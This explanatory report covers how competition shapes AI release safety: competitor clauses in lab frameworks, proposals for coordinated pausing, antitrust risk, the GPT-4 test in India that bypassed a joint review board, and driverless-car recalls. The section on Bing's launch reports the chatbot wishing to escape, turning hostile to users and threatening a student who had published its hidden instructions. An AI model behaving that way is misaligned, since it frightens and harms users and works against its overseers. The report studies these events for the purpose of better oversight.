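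Enmity between rivals is perhaps the easiest factor to change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) considers one way to reduce it.

Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to donate a large share of any enormous profits. A developer loses less if the rival who beats it has made that promise, so it has less reason to cut corners on safety.

### Competitor clauses in the safety frameworks

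OpenAI added the most explicit competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in 2025. If another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI can lower the safeguards it requires for that type of risk. It has to meet four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this.
- It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
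- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back this up.

As in the threshold rule, caution prevents less harm if customers can get an equally dangerous model elsewhere. The fourth condition stops two companies from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because they can't both be the more protective one. But it still ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful company in the field. If a rival's safeguards stopped 40% of attacks and OpenAI's stopped 95%, OpenAI could drop to 41% and still meet the fourth condition, so preventing a drop that large depends mostly on the second condition. OpenAI's own staff and leadership judge whether the company has met that second condition.

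The first condition may be the hardest to meet. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), OpenAI says it increasingly makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company in that position can hardly confirm anything rigorously about a rival's safeguards. OpenAI will either rarely be able to use the clause or accept weaker proof under pressure.

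In its 2018 charter, by contrast, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building human-level AI first. In the terms of the race model, OpenAI promised zero enmity toward that kind of rival.

Anthropic widened the exception in its safety policy over time. The 2023 policy committed it to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It could loosen that commitment only in consultation with governments and in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the October 2024 version, any developer could trigger the exception by passing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US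 government to regulate.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models. The company's other reasons were that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that companies probably couldn't implement some of the strongest security measures without government help.

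The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publish safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic would still consider a delay if it were leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. This resembles how the leader behaves in the race model, taking precautions in proportion to its lead.

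The November delay fits that pattern. Anthropic said no security incident had prompted it, and that it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Critics and admirers agreed that Anthropic was in or near the lead at the time. Anthropic has still slowed down under the weaker policy while leading, but nobody has yet seen what it would do if it were well behind.

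Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a looser provision. It describes some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, because they do much less good if only one company adopts them, and adds that whether Google adopts them may depend on what others do. The framework does not require Google to confirm a rival's behavior or announce a change.

Meta's February 2025 framework includes competition in its definition of risk, so it needs no separate exception for a rival's release. It treats a model as a critical risk if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a model no longer meets that test once a rival has released one that can do the same thing. This makes some sense when judging one model at a time. But several companies could each release a similar model and each conclude that theirs added little, leaving defenders with several dangerous models to deal with, some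 perhaps with open weights.

### The case against Anthropic's change

On November 18, 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cite the February change, The Next Web reported. By November 24, the center had counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist Max Tegmark and some people who want AI to develop faster.

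Twelve days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay defending what Anthropic calls its "race to the top" strategy, in which it tries to succeed commercially with good safety practices so that other companies will copy them. Amodei writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes him calling a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

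In reply, thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can lead a race to the top from second place. By competing for first, Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build more powerful systems sooner. This is a good objection. The recruiting story is some evidence that rivals copy good practices, but it doesn't show that Anthropic needs the most capable model for that to happen.

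Amodei's best argument for new laws also counts against the February decision. He contends that a single company can put the public at risk by backing out of its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. Anthropic had dropped such a commitment nine months earlier. He could answer that this is why he wants a law, and it is consistent to ask the government to enforce a rule that a company won't follow alone. But people have less reason to rely on the voluntary steps Anthropic has announced since.

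Dave Karpf objects more broadly to Anthropic's role. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed slowing down. A slower pace might suit the leading company, whether or not its chief executive is sincere.

### Attempts to slow down together

Armstrong and colleagues' model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. Suppose the lead is 0.2, enmity is 1, and both teams must keep a safety level of at least 0.5. The follower can't go below 0.5, so the leader can raise its own safety to 0.7 and still win. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to 30%. If a rollback then uses up half the lead, the chance rises to 40%, compared with 90% without the minimum. The minimum reduces the risk this much only if both teams follow it.

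OpenAI suggested something similar in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which raised the possibility of an agreed yearly limit on how fast the most capable AI could improve. In the same year, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out a more detailed scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails the tests, its developer pauses some of its work.
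3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too.
4. They analyze the problem and put safeguards in place.
5. Each developer resumes only when it meets certain safety thresholds.

In the third step, rivals also pause while the first company fixes its model, which addresses the main competitive disadvantage of a rollback. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, hire a single auditor to test all their models, or pause because the law requires it. But a developer might test less thoroughly if it knows a failed test will stop the whole industry, and a trailing company might be glad to report a failure that hurts the leader more. A single auditor would help with both problems.

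Companies may also hold back in response to one another without an agreement. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi proposed that Anthropic withhold new top-level models until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. He advised against announcing it, for legal reasons. But if a company holds back silently, rivals may think it has nothing ready to release.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, made joint restraint a much more prominent idea. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company with employee-level access, a step Anthropic committed to without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach a global agreement. The evaluators matter for these agreements because outsiders can't see most of what they would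 need to check. Satellites can count missiles, but a data center training its own successor looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes, as The New Indian Express points out.

Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it is modeled on FINRA, the private organization that regulates US brokers. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they went ahead without it and hoped to launch by early 2027.

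FINRA's power comes largely from the government. The law requires most brokers to belong to it, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. A body that AI companies could leave at any time would have much less influence over a company that wanted to release a model against the body's advice. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, has a similar weakness. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but the accord creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

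In November, OpenAI proposed a shared minimum based on two principles. There should be limits, which can change over time, on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost", and that shared standards would keep cautious companies from being at a disadvantage.

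The proposal would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity is precise, takes little computing to measure, and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of exam questions. But scores are comparable only if companies test on the same text and calculate them the same way. InfoCom's report on the proposal says that OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could stay within a perplexity limit while its model became much more capable in other ways. The proposal also doesn't settle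 who would enforce the thresholds.

### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including price fixing and limits on output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

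The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a limit on output, in which case even a compelling safety argument probably wouldn't help. An agreement to fund safety research together would be much easier to defend if each company still set its own timetable. Existing law gives joint research some protection, but only part of what a pacing agreement would need.

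On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat the chief executives' public support for Amodei's essay as part of an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Public statements of support are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, but a lawsuit like this could still make company lawyers wary of any contact with rivals about a release.

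Specialists disagree about how serious the problem is. Clubic quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies hurt themselves by talking about slowing down rather than about developing safety procedures together. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run and are lawful. Roger Alford, a former senior official in the same division, warns that companies that agree not to adopt some safety measure could face charges of conspiring to keep quality down.

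Europe has a precedent for Alford's point. Several carmakers worked together on technology to clean exhaust fumes, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. An AI standards body could face similar penalties if its members treated a shared safety standard as the most any of them should do.

US companies also have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The government withdrew its guidelines in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suspicion is reasonable, since the companies asking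 for the exemption would gain most from keeping newcomers out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the same complaint about rules that only large companies can afford to follow. A narrow exemption would meet some of these objections. It could cover only pauses that follow a failed safety test, set a time limit and require the companies to notify the government.

Without an exemption, a company that finds a dangerous flaw can roll back its own model and publish what it found, but it takes a serious legal risk if it asks rivals to promise to wait while it fixes the problem.

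## GPT-4 in India and Bing, 2022–2023: a review board bypassed

Partners can agree to joint safety checks more easily than rivals can. In 2021, OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint release committee called the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, supplied the computers that trained its models and built the models into its own products. Either company could release a dangerous model to the public, so a committee inside OpenAI alone would have missed anything Microsoft released.

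### How the joint board was supposed to work

Microsoft described the process in a policy paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or before either company put it into a product. For each review, company staff documented how they had looked for, measured and dealt with risks, sometimes with help from outside testers. Microsoft then ran its own second review of the finished product, where it could test additional safeguards.

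The joint board therefore relied on the companies to submit releases for review. Microsoft described no way for the board to discover a release that nobody had submitted, and no penalty for a company that skipped the review.

### The test in India

OpenAI finished GPT-4's initial training in August 2022 and spent roughly the next six months training it further to make it more helpful and less harmful. Before that work was finished, Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing, and tested it on users in India without the joint board's approval. The users didn't know which model they were talking to.

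Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the test in The New Yorker in April 2026, after more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's summary of their investigation, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft went ahead with it against OpenAI's advice. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told Farrow and Marantz the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

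Microsoft's account of the test changed over time. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may well be true, but it doesn't establish which model Indian users had two years later. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that Microsoft denied this. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told The New York Times that the India tests had not used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had.

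Former employees also had a financial reason to keep quiet. Fortune (2024) reported that when Hilton left OpenAI in early 2023, he signed an agreement not to criticize the company because he would otherwise have lost shares he had already earned. He could not disclose that the agreement existed.

OpenAI director Tasha McCauley heard about the India test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. It's unclear whether he knew. According to Madhyamam's summary, nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, lists the test among the things Altman failed to tell the directors, which suggests that he did know. Both could be right if he found out after the test began but before the meeting, but the public accounts don't give precise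 enough dates to tell.

### Bing's launch against Google

Microsoft announced its new Bing chatbot on February 7, 2023, a day after Google announced a rival called Bard. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the launch that "the race starts today". Google dominated web search, and Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. Microsoft's own share was small, so it had little to lose in search and a lot to gain by moving first.

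OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of launching a chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* adds that the warning mentioned "inaccurate or bizarre" responses. Microsoft released the chatbot only to people on a waiting list and did not confirm that it ran on GPT-4 until OpenAI announced the model in March.

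Bizarre responses appeared within days. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, the chatbot called itself Sydney, wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine and declared its love for him. Fortune (2023) reported that it also told him he was not happily married. The exchange left Roose "deeply unsettled", according to Mollman (2023). The chatbot was hostile to other users, insisting to one that the year was still 2022 and calling him a bad user. It told a student who had published its hidden instructions that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first.

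According to The Decoder, Microsoft had already received similar complaints in November 2022, when it tested the chatbot in India and Indonesia and users said it was rude. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reports that some of those complaints were still online when the chatbot launched. Some of those users may not have been talking to GPT-4, but they described the same behavior from a chatbot with the same name.

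Mikhail Parakhin, a senior executive on the project, wrote in a post quoted by Willison that Microsoft's own testing had missed a problem that could arise when a user sent rude or strange messages for several turns. The model could lose track of who had said what and begin predicting the user's next message instead of replying. A tester who asked only a few questions would not see this.

Microsoft argued that only public use could reveal such problems. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, as saying that month, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." His argument has some merit, because employees are unlikely to argue with a search engine for two hours. But Microsoft had already tested the chatbot with people in India, and the same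 problem still appeared at launch. A joint review of the India test would have given someone outside the Bing team a reason to ask what those users had reported.

### Capping conversations instead of withdrawing the chatbot

On February 15, Microsoft wrote that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model. It also said that people were using Bing for "social entertainment", which it had not fully expected. Two days later it limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, counting a user's message and the reply as one turn. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new conversation, and the chatbot could no longer use the earlier messages.

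Microsoft began loosening the caps almost immediately. On February 21 it allowed six turns per conversation and 60 per day, and by early June it allowed 30 and 300.

The cap on conversation length had most of the effect because it stopped a conversation before the confusion that Parakhin described could build up. The daily cap limited each person's total use, but a person could still have ten separate five-turn conversations in a day. In the classification of deployment corrections, the length cap is a limit on capabilities and the daily cap is a limit on frequency.

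A rollback would have been fairly easy. Users could have fallen back on ordinary Bing search, which was still running, and no business yet depended on the ten-day-old chatbot. The main drawback was that Microsoft would have withdrawn its answer to Google in the first two weeks of their contest. Microsoft had pulled Tay quickly in 2016, when it faced no such contest, but Tay had also posted racist messages in public, while Bing mostly upset the person using it.

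The cap also took much less away from users than a rollback would have. Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, so most people lost very little. The known harm was mainly distress and misinformation, and the long conversations that caused the worst of it were easy to cut off. The cap therefore looks like a sensible choice. Launching without it is harder to defend, because Microsoft could have set the same limit on the first day if it had acted on the complaints from November.

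In October 2023, Microsoft still listed limits on conversation length among Bing's safeguards, along with content filters and standing instructions to the model. The limits worked because the failure had a visible cause that took time to develop. A cap of five turns would not stop a model from giving dangerous instructions in its first reply.

The competitive gain also turned out to be small. At the end of 2023, Bing's share of the global search market was less than one percentage point higher than before the launch. Microsoft couldn't have known that in February, but a delay of a month or two would probably have hurt it much less than its executives feared.

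### The dispute over safety approvals

OpenAI's directors had other reasons to doubt what they heard about the joint board. According to Hagey, Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy, later learned that it had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports a similar account from Farrow, who wrote that Toner asked for documentation and found that the most controversial features had not been approved.

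One of the disputed features appears to have been custom fine-tuning, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples and can weaken its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report published with the model in March 2023, explicitly excluded custom fine-tuning. A director who relied on the public documents would have learned nothing about the feature's safety.

A similar dispute arose in 2023. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, testified by video in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports that when a lawyer asked Murati whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Hagey identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a faster successor to GPT-4, and writes that OpenAI's top lawyer told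 Murati he had said no such thing.

| Question | Critical account | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Did the India test use GPT-4? | Kokotajlo and The New Yorker: yes | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it |
| Did Altman know about the test when he met the directors? | Hagey's account implies that he did | Madhyamam: nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time |
| Had the joint board approved the three enhancements? | Toner: only one | Altman reportedly told the directors that it had approved all three |
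| Had lawyers exempted the later model from review? | Murati: no | Altman reportedly told her that they had |

The directors fired Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Hundreds of employees threatened to leave, Microsoft intervened, and he returned within days. Toner and McCauley left the board. In May 2024 Toner said on a podcast that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes were working. McCauley gave similar testimony at the trial, Piedmont Exedra reported: "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

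OpenAI replied to Toner through its new chair, Bret Taylor, who cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The review concluded that concerns about product safety were not the reason for Altman's firing. That doesn't answer Toner's complaint that Altman misinformed the directors about safety reviews. They could have been right about that and fired him because they no longer trusted him, without believing that any particular product was dangerous.

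The witnesses are not neutral. Musk owns a competing AI company, Murati now runs one, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats in the dispute. *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (Axios, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Toner and the former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever to attack Altman's credibility at the trial. But Murati spoke under oath, and her account and Toner's describe the same kind of problem at different times. Together, the two accounts are fairly strong evidence that people inside OpenAI received wrong information about which reviews had taken place, but weaker evidence that Altman meant to mislead anyone, because he could have misunderstood his own staff.

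Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofits. He testified that a board could not accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and falsely claiming that none was required, even if the model later proved safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was commenting on facts the lawyers asked him to assume. Still, the principle seems right, since directors who excuse a skipped review because nothing went wrong give management a reason to skip the next one.

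### A board that waits for submissions

Microsoft was able to run the India test without the joint board's approval because it already had the model and the users. A stricter arrangement would have blocked Microsoft from connecting a new model to the public until the board approved it. The companies could also have sent the board an automatic notice whenever a new model began answering people outside the two companies. OpenAI's present committees have the same weakness wherever they depend on management to bring them a model.

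The board would have had difficulty enforcing the safety agreement even if it had learned of the breach at once, because OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computing power. Microsoft invested another $10 billion in early 2023, soon after the India test. The directors could fire OpenAI's chief executive, but they had no authority over the people at Microsoft who had run the test.

Microsoft may not have thought it was breaking the agreement. Its description of the review process dates from October 2023, and the rules may have been looser a year earlier. The Bing team also may not have counted a limited trial as a release. If so, the problem was partly the definition of a release, and the companies could have fixed it by requiring a review before any outsider used a new model.

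The joint board's judgment is harder to assess because its records are not public. If Toner's account is right, the board had approved only one of three enhancements, which could mean it was strict or had not yet considered the other two. Microsoft says GPT-4 went through the review process but has not said whether this happened before Bing's launch in February 2023. If the review came before the launch, the board approved a chatbot that began threatening users within days, and the companies needed better testing as well as a way to stop people from skipping the review.

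## Driverless cars: withdrawal under a regulator with recall powers

Microsoft faced no known penalty for bypassing the joint board in India. Companies that put driving software on American roads have less freedom, because regulators can order a recall or take away a permit. Tesla in 2021 and Cruise in 2023 withdrew AI driving software under these rules. Tesla's withdrawal lasted two days, while Cruise never carried paying passengers in driverless cars again.

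### How a software recall works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and federal law requires them to recall a vehicle if a defect in its performance, construction, components or materials creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, even if nobody has been hurt.

A manufacturer must also recall cars that break a fixed technical standard. In April 2026 Tesla found that a software version could leave the rear-view camera screen blank for up to 11 seconds after a car woke up. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026) covers 218,868 cars and lists no crashes. Because the standard sets how quickly the image must appear, Tesla didn't have to estimate how many people a blank screen might injure.

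Once a company decides a recall is necessary, it has five working days to file a report, which NHTSA publishes. The report gives the fault, the number of vehicles, the remedy and when the company learned of the problem. The company must also tell owners and repair the cars for free. Most companies file a report before NHTSA orders a recall. If a company refuses to recall its cars, NHTSA can investigate and order it to, though the company can fight the order in court.

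Owners usually don't have to bring their cars in for a software repair. The company sends it over the air, and it can finish before most owners hear of a problem. According to NHTSA, as quoted by InsideEVs, a manufacturer must still file a recall notice when an over-the-air update fixes a safety defect. Otherwise, a company could repair dangerous software without leaving a public record.

Cars with nobody at the wheel also need state permission in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test and operate them, and the Public Utilities Commission permits companies to carry paying passengers. Suspending a permit is faster than ordering a recall, and it puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to show that its cars are safe. To force a recall, NHTSA has to show that a defect exists. Developers of general-purpose AI models mostly need no comparable permit.

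### Tesla's two-day rollback

Full Self-Driving Beta was driver-assistance software that a limited group of Tesla owners tested on public roads while remaining responsible for the car. Tesla released version 10.3 late on October 23, 2021, and by the next morning drivers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden emergency braking. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) traces the fault to two computer chips that could lose contact when a parked car woke from a low-power mode. The neural networks on one chip then ran unevenly and sometimes gave nearby vehicles a negative speed, as if they were moving backward, so the car braked when no collision was coming.

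Within hours Tesla had cancelled the update for cars that hadn't installed it. On cars that had, it turned off the warnings and automatic braking, restored an earlier version, or did both. Elon Musk, its chief executive, announced that day that the company was temporarily rolling back to version 10.2. Engineers reproduced the fault by Sunday evening and tested a correction overnight, and Tesla began sending it out on Monday morning. On Tuesday it decided to issue a recall, and on Friday it filed the report.

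The original filing covered 11,704 cars. Tesla amended it that December, raising the number to 11,728 and reporting 39 customer complaints but no known crashes or injuries. Every affected car had the corrected software by November 12.

Few rollbacks are easier than this one. The fault was obvious to drivers, the fallback version worked, and owners could still drive their cars in the meantime. They had already bought the cars, so a rival couldn't win them over in two days. Under the threshold rule, Tesla lost almost nothing by reverting. The main drawback was probably to safety, since a car with its automatic braking turned off can't brake automatically for a real obstacle. Tesla evidently decided that turning the feature off for a day was safer than letting the false alarms continue.

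The rollback came two days before Tesla decided on a recall, so the recall rules didn't cause it. But because of those rules, outsiders have a dated account of the fault and the repair instead of just Musk's announcement.

### Why Cruise kept its cars on the road

Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), had a harder decision. On the night of October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

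Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate Cruise's response, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the Public Utilities Commission. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. They found that Cruise's staff worked out what had happened within hours. At 3:45 a.m. Matthew Wood, the director of systems integrity, posted a message about the car's second movement in a channel with 77 employees. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where the dragging was discussed.

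At 12:40 p.m., engineering and safety staff asked senior leaders whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data didn't justify grounding it, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". He also said it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, because the software could have kept looking for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet.

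Vogt had some grounds for this. The crash was the first to injure a pedestrian in over five million miles of driving by Cruise cars. In its later recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That's a low risk for a small fleet waiting a few weeks for a repair, but Cruise planned to grow. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would have such a crash between once every two years and five times a year.

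The bigger weakness is how the decision was made. Two executives who were trying to expand the business settled the question the day after the crash, and that evening the leadership closed the emergency group handling it. Some employees asked for a smaller group to keep meeting. The chief legal officer supported the idea, but nobody set one up.

### What Cruise told regulators

By then Cruise had briefed the regulators. Its leaders had spent the night trying to correct news reports that wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first collision. They knew about the dragging by morning but chose not to tell the press. Staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman.

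Before the NHTSA meeting, one of Cruise's lawyers called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", but nobody raised it at the meeting. Wood tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but his internet connection kept failing and NHTSA's staff didn't see all of it. Cruise sent them the full video that afternoon.

The DMV's director was already due at Cruise's office that day to discuss expanding the fleet. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting remembered Wood playing the full video, though connection problems may have hidden the end. The DMV said the footage had stopped before the car's second movement. A forensic check of Wood's computer couldn't settle which account was right. Quinn Emanuel reasonably treated the question as secondary, since Cruise clearly hadn't mentioned the dragging to the DMV. One employee said a colleague was relieved after the meeting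 and said something like "we dodged a bullet".

Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash involving automated driving. Cruise left the work largely to a paralegal, who didn't know about the dragging when he filed the first report. In the second, a week later, Cruise reported no updates. It included the dragging in the third report after GM urged it to.

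### The suspension, the recall and the fines

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate and test cars without a driver, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to change their software so that a car would stay still after a collision like this one. Cruise's founders and nine other leaders left, and the company laid off 24% of its workforce, according to CBT News.

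Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for Cruise and GM, blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead them. It didn't interview the regulators. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) summarizes the cause as technical difficulties, bad decisions and misplaced priorities. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with the explanation that internet connections were bad, though it concerns the written report and not the meetings.

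Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. Cruise paid $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA and $500,000 in the criminal case. Fortune (2024) reported that it had offered the Public Utilities Commission $75,000 over the alleged cover-up, which could have brought a fine of $1.5 million. Cruise eventually settled with the commission for $112,500, bringing the total to about $2.1 million. It had lost $732 million in the three months before the collision, or roughly $8 million a day, so the fines equaled about six hours of losses.

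### Waymo's repeated recalls

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had been Cruise's main rival in San Francisco. It has since had several recalls of its own, and the one over school buses most closely resembles a rollback decision at an AI company. In certain situations, Waymo's cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that the behavior appeared only with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what others would do. The software could mistakenly treat the car as blocking the bus and move it out of the way.

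The previous release didn't have this problem, but Waymo's report doesn't mention returning to that release. The first known incident was on September 22. On October 30 Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule, and the company installed it across the fleet between November 5 and 17. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions. In early December its Safety Board decided on a recall after reviewing evidence that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

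Comparing robotaxis with human drivers helps decide whether they should be on the road at all, and Waymo does well on this comparison. Its safety chief said its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But a rollback decision should compare the harm caused by the new software with the harm caused by the old. If the August release was safer in other ways, as it may have been, fixing it rather than rolling it back was the right choice, but Waymo's report doesn't compare the two versions.

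Waymo also had a smaller correction available, which was to keep its cars off the road while children were going to and from school, as the Austin school district had asked. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email NHTSA sent on November 24, Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo had done so or planned to. A year later, the agency opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix had worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

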